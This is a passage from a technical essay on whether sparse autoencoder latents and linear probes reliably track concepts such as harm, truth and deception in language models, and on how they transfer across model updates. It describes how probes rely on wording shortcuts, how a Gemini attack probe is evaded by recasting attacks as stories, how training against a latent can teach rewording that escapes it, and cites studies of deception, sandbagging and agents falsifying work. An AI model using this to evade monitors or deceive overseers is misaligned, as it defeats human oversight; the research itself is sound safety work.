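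One study tested whether latents could be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first, as if they were activations. This "meta-SAE" used about four of its 2,304 latents to rebuild each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions.

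Larger dictionaries also combine features as well as dividing them. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape if two are active at a time, one for the colour and one for the shape. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours it. A developer who wanted to suppress "blue" would then have no latent for blue alone, only three that each combine it with a shape.

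Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That is sensible for exploring a model, but it makes the boundaries of an optimisation target depend partly on the size the developer chose.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a good SAE from a bad one. They trained normal SAEs and compared them with three versions in which random numbers largely fixed some of the parts:

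- In the frozen decoder version, the directions that latents add to the reconstruction are random and never change. Training can still adjust when each latent is active.
- In the frozen encoder version, the directions that detect latents are random and never change. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each decoder direction may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

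The table gives their results for one SAE type (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents and 160 active per token. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five most relevant latents for a concept, such as a profession or a language. Random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

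| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The automatic labels scored nearly the same on average for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Scores were lower for the SAE with a frozen encoder, where only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Even so, some latents with random detecting directions got good labels, which fits the earlier finding that many labels still score well on an SAE trained on a model with random weights. An SAE has so many latents that a few will match almost any concept by chance.

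Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match trained SAEs seems a little too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that point, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. However, when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which cuts that 0.6 to about 0.31, probing with one latent fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. So learned directions seem to help, but they improve scores on these tests only slightly.

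The gap between good scores and correct features was much wider on artificial data, where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some common and many rare, with about 20 active at a time. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. In an easier version with equally common features, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but on real activations it had no comparable advantage over its random versions. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches its concept, and a developer choosing a target needs to test the latent directly on labelled examples of that concept.

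Explained variance can also mislead because, in some models, a few huge values make almost all activations vary along one direction, and an SAE gets an excellent score by rebuilding that direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. They suggest removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which reduced the remaining error by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

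### SAE latents against ordinary probes

A developer who has labelled examples can train a probe on the whole activation instead of using a latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary methods in conditions where they expected latents to help, such as few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Latents that already correspond to concepts should make it easier to learn the right rule from poor data. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods and picking the best method for each case brought no consistent gain. SAEs also seemed useful for spotting misleading patterns in a dataset, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

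In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers call these results substantially more negative than those they published a few months earlier. They also warn that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on tasks people care about.

In a test closer to the use in question, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. The team had thought that a probe on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. After these results, it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

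These results shouldn't be very surprising, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation. The latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. Any advantage would have to come from presenting the information more conveniently. The comparisons also favour probes in one respect, since they all start from labelled examples of a known concept, while SAEs can help researchers find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Once someone has labelled such a concept, though, there is little reason to expect the latent to detect it better than a probe.

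### The same meaning in other words

A latent for a concept should stay active when the concept is expressed in different words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on TopK SAEs for GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They paraphrased texts on which a latent was active and measured how often it remained active. As they increased both the dictionary size and the number of active latents, k, common latents remained active in over 95% of cases, but the rate for rare latents fell from 65% to 58.5%.

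They then varied the two settings separately. Dictionary size made little difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. The rate fell because, although a larger k lets more latents in, many latents then have almost the same score near the cut-off, and a small change in wording can reorder them. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94% of cases, and those farthest above it in 0.6%.

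Some of these losses are legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes the word. Huang and colleagues reduced the losses by adding a training term that encourages latents active on the original text to rank above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points with little loss of accuracy, but many rare latents would still drop out. The cut-off also gives an optimiser another way to lower a TopK reading. It can leave the target latent's score unchanged and raise the scores of competing latents until the target falls out of the top k.

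### Penalising an "insult" latent

Suppose a developer finds a latent labelled "insult" that is active on 80% of a model's insults, and trains the model to lower the latent's reading. On the other 20%, the reading is exactly zero and stays there under small changes in the model's activation. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero, so the penalty doesn't directly train the model against those insults. If absorption caused the gap, the missed insults might be all those that use "idiot", because that word has its own latent, rather than a random fifth.

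What happens to them depends on two quantities. Let a be the share of missed insults that disappear anyway, because the training makes the model politer in general. Let r be the share of detected insults that the model rewrites in a form the latent misses, instead of dropping them. If training succeeds in bringing the reading to zero, the share of the original insults that remains is

0.2(1 − a) + 0.8r

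With a = r = 0, 20% of the insults remain. With a = 0.5 and r = 0, only 10% remain, which is better than the latent's recall would suggest. If the rest of the training rewards harsh humour, it favours continued insults, and with a = 0 and r = 0.25, 40% remain. At r = 1, the model insults people as often as before, but now always calls them idiots. The latent's reading is zero in all four cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one occurred.

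The natural response is to penalise "idiot" as part of a group with any other latents that respond to insults. If the group detects 95% of insults, the formula becomes 0.05(1 − a) + 0.95r. With a = r = 0, only 5% of the insults remain. A larger group probably also lowers r, because it is harder to evade. But if r stayed at 0.25 and a at 0, about 29% would remain.

Each latent added to the group is also active on some text that is not an insult. The "idiot" latent is presumably active on discussions of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Similarly, penalising the "short" latent to suppress words that begin with S would mostly suppress the word "short". Suppose the group has ten latents, each active by mistake on a different 0.1% of harmless sentences. Among 100,000 sentences with 100 insults, the group would flag 95 insults and about 1,000 harmless sentences, so training would act on roughly ten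 harmless sentences for every insult. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more insults.

Finally, the developer has to know which latents belong in the group, and can't tell from the labels alone. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent for "short" carries part of the concept "starts with S" only by comparing the SAE with a probe trained on labelled words. A developer with enough labelled insults to assemble the group properly could use them to train a probe for insults directly.

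## What a probe reads, and how far that is the concept

Training a probe on labelled insults avoids having to assemble a group of latents. But many directions can separate the same examples, so the probe's direction also depends on the fitting method and on everything else that differs between the insults and the non-insults.

### Three ways to fit a direction

Suppose that a model's activations have only two components, and that a researcher has collected activations for four true statements and four false ones:

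- True: (7, 3), (1, −3), (5, −1), (3, 1)
- False: (−1, 3), (−7, −3), (−3, −1), (−5, 1)

The true statements average (4, 0) and the false ones (−4, 0). Within each group, the activations vary mostly along the diagonal where both components rise together. We'll assume this variation reflects how formal the wording is.

The difference of means is (8, 0), which points along the first component, so the reading is simply z = h₁.

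The covariance-adjusted discriminant corrects that direction for the variation within the groups:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much the components vary within the groups, separately and together. In this example each component has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so w points along (5, −4) and the reading, after rescaling, is z = h₁ − 0.8h₂. Subtracting 0.8h₂ cancels much of what formality adds to h₁.

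Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If some direction separates the groups perfectly, scaling up the weights along it always lowers this loss. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that the probe's direction then settles on the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which here gives z = h₁ − 0.5h₂. A penalty on large weights stops this process early, and a very strong penalty turns the direction back towards the difference of means. The strength of the penalty therefore also affects what the probe measures.

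With a threshold of 0, all three readings classify the eight training statements correctly, but they disagree on two new statements. One is a false statement in very formal language, at (−4, 0) + (6, 6) = (2, 6). The other is a true statement with a property that was absent from the training data and affects only the second component, at (4, 0) + (0, 6) = (4, 6).

| Statement | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Covariance-adjusted |
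|---|---|---|---|
| Training, true | 1 to 7 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Training, false | −7 to −1 | −5.5 to −2.5 | −5.8 to −2.2 |
| New, false: (2, 6) | 2 | −1 | −2.8 |
| New, true: (4, 6) | 4 | 1 | −0.8 |

The difference of means gets the false statement wrong, and the covariance-adjusted direction gets the true one wrong. Logistic regression happens to get both right, but it would fail too if the new property added 9 instead of 6. The training data contain no information about this property, so they can't show which direction is best.

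When a model's activations have more components than there are training examples, some direction will separate almost any set of examples, even with random labels, so perfect training accuracy means very little. Accuracy on new data doesn't identify a single direction either. On the larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means and logistic regression transferred about equally well to new kinds of statement, but the difference of means usually changed the model's output more when added to its activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) divides probes into geometric ones, which include the difference of means and the widest-gap classifier (a support vector machine), and statistical ones, which include logistic regression. As the example shows, this division isn't sharp, because logistic regression without a penalty ends up with the widest-gap direction.

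### Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only text

A probe can score well by detecting wording that correlates with the label. One check is to train a simple classifier on the text alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it has found anything deeper than wording.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this check on probes for malicious prompts. They combined seven public sets of malicious prompts with four sets of harmless ones, and trained each probe on the last token's activation. Their text-only baseline was naive Bayes, which counts words or short sequences of words and computes

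score = log(P(malicious) / P(harmless)) + Σₖ nₖ log(P(k | malicious) / P(k | harmless))

where nₖ is the number of times that item k occurs in the prompt. It has no information about meaning beyond these counts. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

The probes then failed on new datasets. The researchers trained them on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes identified between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two unfamiliar datasets. On Llama-3.1-70B, the accuracy of a probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions fell from 99.4% to about 0.5%. The probes still classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly, so they classified most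 new prompts of either kind as harmless. The choice of training data may partly explain this. If the malicious examples are questions and the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can separate them by form, and it will then classify a malicious instruction as harmless.

To test for such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the prompts correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

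This is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and trigger words, but weaker evidence about probes in general. The researchers report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the drop on new datasets could come from a general shift in the readings, which a new threshold would correct. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The problem was that the training data let the probes succeed without using whatever information the models have about harm.

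### Truth and deception outside the training data

Early research on truth probes ran into the same problem. Marks and Tegmark report Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that existing truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". One explanation is that these probes detect how closely two things are associated. Such a probe would respond similarly to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because both associate Paris with France, even though only the first is true.

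Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. It was 0.85 for simple statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Training probes on both kinds makes probability an unreliable guide to truth, and it improved their accuracy on other negated statements. On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance where truth and probability diverged. So these models seem to represent something about truth that is more general than plausibility. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

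Detecting deception is harder because a deceptive answer need not contain a false statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a widely used deception probe on simple factual statements, each placed after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached an AUC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

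Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe of the same design on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, some of them from Liars' Bench, a large benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in late 2025. The average AUC was only 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 on factual questions where the model was under pressure to lie. On those questions, the probe scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than the reverse. Probes trained on each dataset separately reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information, but no single direction found from the simple instructions worked for all the datasets.

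The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUC among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Choosing the best wording on validation data raised the average AUC to 0.721, and choosing the best one for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive. That may be so, but the training labels record which instruction the model received, so the wording would matter just as much if the probes detected the instruction itself. If a developer used such a probe to train against deception, the training target would depend heavily on the wording of a sentence in a prompt.

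von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the instruction from the answer. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. This is a broad definition, since playing a role is not clearly deceptive, but users could be misled either way.

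In the main comparison, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals whether the answer is true. In a stricter version, the true and false answers both follow the flat-earther prompt. Another test pairs a right answer that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that obeys it. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

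| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same role prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Roles with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
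| Similar facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes seem to track obedience to instructions at least partly, because in ordinary training data the honest answer is usually also the obedient one. The researchers' own probe, in the last row, avoids this because its training data include questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, for which the obedient answer is false. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training data were designed for that problem, but its score with the role prompts is evidence of better validity.

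Passing several such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is valid. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and on two other tests for shortcuts, yet its AUC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are other shortcuts they haven't identified.

### Clusters found without labels

If labels bring in unwanted correlations, it is tempting to do without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find truth from its logical structure alone. It takes a yes-or-no question and records one activation for the question followed by "Yes" and another for the question followed by "No". After removing the average difference between "Yes" and "No" activations, it fits a probe whose outputs p₊ and p₋, between 0 and 1, minimise

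(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two outputs to add up to 1, since exactly one answer is true. The second prevents the probe from giving both answers 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features unrelated to knowledge also satisfy these conditions. For example, let f be 1 if a question is about animals and 0 otherwise. A probe with p₊ = f and p₋ = 1 − f predicts "Yes" for every question about animals and "No" for every other question. Both terms of the loss are then zero, as they would be for a perfect truth probe. Whether a linear probe can find this solution depends on what the activations contain, but the loss does not favour truth over it.

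Farquhar and colleagues found cases in which CCS and other unsupervised methods picked out a prominent feature unrelated to knowledge. They concluded that such methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. They also expect that it will remain difficult to distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Clusters in a plot of the activations are open to the same objection. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations along the directions in which they varied most. True and false statements often formed separate clusters, but in LLaMA-2-7B some comparisons of numbers clustered by whether they contained the word "eighty". Where truth did stand out, it was partly because the researchers had written statements that varied in little else. CCS also transferred well between their datasets on the larger models. These results suggest that unsupervised methods can find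 a concept when the data make it prominent. But building such data takes much the same knowledge of the concept as labelling does.

### A direction that changes during a conversation

Even a carefully fitted direction may not keep its meaning from one part of a conversation to another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions and the activation at the answer. They then tracked the sum, over all questions, of

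z(factual answer) − z(non-factual answer)

which is positive if the probe separates the answers correctly and negative if it has them the wrong way round.

Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving a couple of examples of reversed answers turned the sum negative. To rule out that the probe merely tracked the expected response, the researchers refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness, and another in which the model described the power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions related to the conversation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped with each change of speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

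The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% over that conversation, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and don't take this as a change in its underlying beliefs. On that reading, the probe measures something like "true according to the current speaker". That may be a good feature of the model, but it is the wrong one for detecting falsehoods. A developer who rewarded a high factuality reading late in the chakra conversation would be rewarding false claims about chakras.

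The experiments cover only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Von Klinski and colleagues' better training data might also help, since their probe kept working when models played a role. However, they tested only single exchanges, so it is unclear whether the probe would work in a long conversation.

### Probes that work in production

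Probes can still be good enough for practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The best probes made about as few errors as a language model given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The training data addressed the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues exposed. It included both real attacks and harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. Security experts selected and labelled these examples. The data also included conversations that gradually turned malicious and similar ones that never did.

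How readings were combined across tokens mattered just as much. A linear probe that averaged them missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, where harmless tokens dominate the average. If 100 attack tokens each have a reading of 10 and 900,000 harmless tokens each have a reading of −1, the average is −0.999. Taking the highest single reading avoids this, but one of 900,000 harmless tokens may easily have a high reading by chance, and one version of this approach raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless ones, although it was trained only on short texts.

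The researchers also chose the threshold to suit the probe's use, by minimising a weighted sum of errors on separate validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Even when a probe has a high AUC, its detection rate can depend heavily on the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for agents that falsify their work had an AUC of 0.979, but it detected only 57% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 19% at 1%.

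When the Gemini probe's reading falls in an uncertain middle range, a language model decides the case instead. Passing on 8% of cases this way gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

The probe was still fairly easy to evade. It missed about 9% of plainly worded attacks, but 42% after Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them as part of a story. A check confirmed that the rewritten attacks still produced harmful answers.

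## What happens to a feature when the model changes

Google's probes for cyberattacks read the activations of particular versions of Gemini, and developers replace their models often. If a probe fails on the next version, its owner has to fit it again. A developer who used its reading as a target has been aiming at something the new model may no longer contain. The risk depends on the kind of change:

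- Light reinforcement learning rewards an existing model for correct answers over a fairly short run.
- Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Developers usually train it on example dialogues first and on human or AI preferences afterwards.
- Distillation trains a model on a large number of answers written by a stronger model.
- Training from scratch starts again from random weights.

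Training from scratch is the only change that discards the old weights. The other changes keep the layers the same shape, so an old probe can run on the new model without adjustment. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the activations of old and new models on the same prompts. After light reinforcement learning, the average cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.9998, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. After distillation, the cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints came from a small public project, so they are weak evidence about the much longer runs used to train current reasoning models.

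### What a rotation does to a frozen probe

Suppose that the activations of harmless and harmful prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and that a probe reads along the line between their centres. Let d be the distance between the centres divided by the spread of each cloud. If the readings in each cloud follow a normal distribution, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Now suppose that fine-tuning turns the line between the centres by an angle θ while the probe stays where it was. Along the probe's direction, the centres are now only d·cos θ apart. The spread is the same as before, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. A turn of 30 degrees therefore leaves cos 30° = 0.87 of the separation. An AUC of 0.93 would fall to about 0.90. A turn of 60 degrees would reduce it to 0.77, and one of 90 degrees to 0.5.

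Real clouds of activations are not round, so rotating them by the same angle can do a probe no damage or a great deal, depending on their shape. Suppose the activations have two components, and the centres of two clouds are 4 apart along the first, where each cloud has a spread of 1. The activations then rotate by 30 degrees while the probe keeps reading the first component. If the activations did not vary along the second component, the distance and the spread both shrink to 0.87 of their original values, so the separation (distance divided by spread) is still 4 and the probe loses nothing. If each cloud had a spread of 10 along the second component, much of that variation enters the reading. The spread of the reading grows to about 5.1, and the separation falls from 4 to 0.7.

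Fine-tuning can also add the same vector v to every activation. Every reading then changes by w·v. The inputs keep the same ranking, so the AUC doesn't change, but nearly all of them may now fall on one side of the old threshold.

### A harm probe on eight successor models

A single-author preprint by Tsatsos from October 2026 directly tests how much of this happens in practice. It covers four base models and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe is a logistic regression on the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens. Its training data come from XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that deliberately contain alarming words. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type, trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so the probe was never trained on the type of prompt used to test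 it. The rotation in the table is the angle between the old and new difference-of-means directions.

| Base model | AUC on base | Rotation, distilled | AUC change | Rotation, chat | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
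| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, and the frozen probe worked about as well as before. These angles are small for a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, typically with a cosine of about 0.016, while a turn of 35 degrees leaves a cosine of 0.82. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them turned by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

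On the distilled models, the angle also overstated the damage. The old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. This fits the harmless case above, in which activations turn partly into directions along which they hardly vary. On the chat models, some results were above the prediction and others below it. Tsatsos calls the whole pattern exploratory.

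A second test used prompts from other sources, including 1,319 from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are benign and 655 from OR-Bench that are toxic. The base probes separated these less well, with AUCs from 0.669 to 0.840, but moving the probes to the successor models again changed the AUCs little (−0.015 to +0.053).

"About as well" does not rule out a loss. The margins of error on XSTest allow for one of up to 0.045 on one distilled model, and those margins are too narrow because the eight training sets overlap. All the base models belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and all the distilled models come from one recipe. Still, the agreement across four families and two sets of prompts is good evidence that a harm probe can keep working after changes of this size.

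### A preserved probe can preserve its errors

A probe that still works after a model update can also keep its faults. Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that used only the text. On XSTest, the best of these classifiers, which counted short character sequences, reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. So the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

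The base probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models. At their default threshold, they had originally flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, at most 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts. Checking only the AUC would have missed this increase, because the ranking barely changed. Training a distilled model to lower the probe's score would penalise it on a large share of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

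### The same information, used differently

A probe may keep its accuracy while the model stops using the information in the same way. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. On newspaper articles, probes typically reached an AUC of about 0.97, but the models' own answers were much worse. Qwen3-8B's answers to the same plain question had an AUC of about 0.40 before post-training and 0.24 after it. At 0.24, the model usually favours the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI-written ones.

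These texts cannot be shared, and word counts separated them as well as the probes did, so they support only limited conclusions. But Laubrock also tested the truth of negated statements, using public data, and found the reverse effect. Probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it, and post-training corrected this. In another experiment, adding 2,000 labelled authorship judgments to the training data moved the answers towards the labels, while the probes on the text itself changed little.

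A change in how later layers use a direction may not matter for a monitor, but it matters a great deal for steering or training, where the developer wants to change what the model does with the concept. If the later layers have learned to use the direction in the opposite way, pushing activations along it could have the opposite effect from before, and the probe's AUC would not show the change.

How well a probe transfers also depends on where in the prompt it reads activations. In the two authorship models with checkpoints for every training stage, the change from the middle layers onward was in the activations after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. Laubrock also cites findings that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Tsatsos gave the chat models raw prompts without those tokens, so a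 probe that reads activations in real conversations might transfer less well.

### Carrying an SAE over

An SAE's task is harder than a probe's because an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on base models work on the matching chat models. On Mistral-7B, reconstructions from the base SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. On the first Gemma 2B model, however, the base SAE reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

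By this measure, SAEs usually transfer. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent still responds to the same texts. Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They found that SAEs trained on the base models reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The base model's features remained relevant in the chat model but were active in different patterns, which the researchers call feature drift. This drift is a problem when a latent is used as a target, because its label describes the texts that activated it in the old model.

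Researchers also use a frozen SAE to find out what training has changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs every checkpoint through the same SAE and defines the drift of a latent as

Δ = (its mean reading after training) − (its mean reading before)

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) justifies a similar method by pointing out that the SAE never changes, so any difference in its readings must come from the model. That is correct, but a latent's reading can rise either because the model represents more of the concept or because training has added to every activation a vector that happens to point partly along the latent's encoder direction. One can tell these apart by checking texts unrelated to the concept. If the reading has risen there too, that suggests the second explanation, and the latent's old threshold is no longer right.

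Most latents may not drift much. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that this mainly moved a small subset of the SAE's latents. Anyone relying on a particular latent still has to check whether it is in that subset. Fine-tuning for safety would presumably move the latents that matter most for safety.

A crosscoder avoids the frozen dictionary by learning one for both models at once. It runs the same text through models A and B and gives each latent a single reading for the two activations,

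z = max(0, eᴬ·hᴬ + eᴮ·hᴮ + b)

but two decoder directions, dᴬ and dᴮ, one to rebuild each activation. If both directions have a substantial length, the models share the feature, and the angle between them shows how far it has turned. If one is close to zero, the feature seems to belong to only one model. The word "seems" is needed because the usual sparsity penalty also charges for the length of the two directions, which can shrink one of them to zero even when the feature exists in both models. Minder and colleagues identified this fault in crosscoders and found that a version which simply keeps the largest readings suffers from it less.

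A crosscoder provides a candidate for the direction in the new model that corresponds to the original target. But it is a kind of SAE, so its features may also depend on the random seed and have gaps caused by absorption.

### Has the probe drifted, or has the model changed its mind?

When a frozen probe gives different readings after an update, the probe may have stopped working, or what it measures may have changed. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents that describe fictitious companies and AI systems as real. One method trained the finished chat model directly. The other, which they call grafting, trained the base model and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

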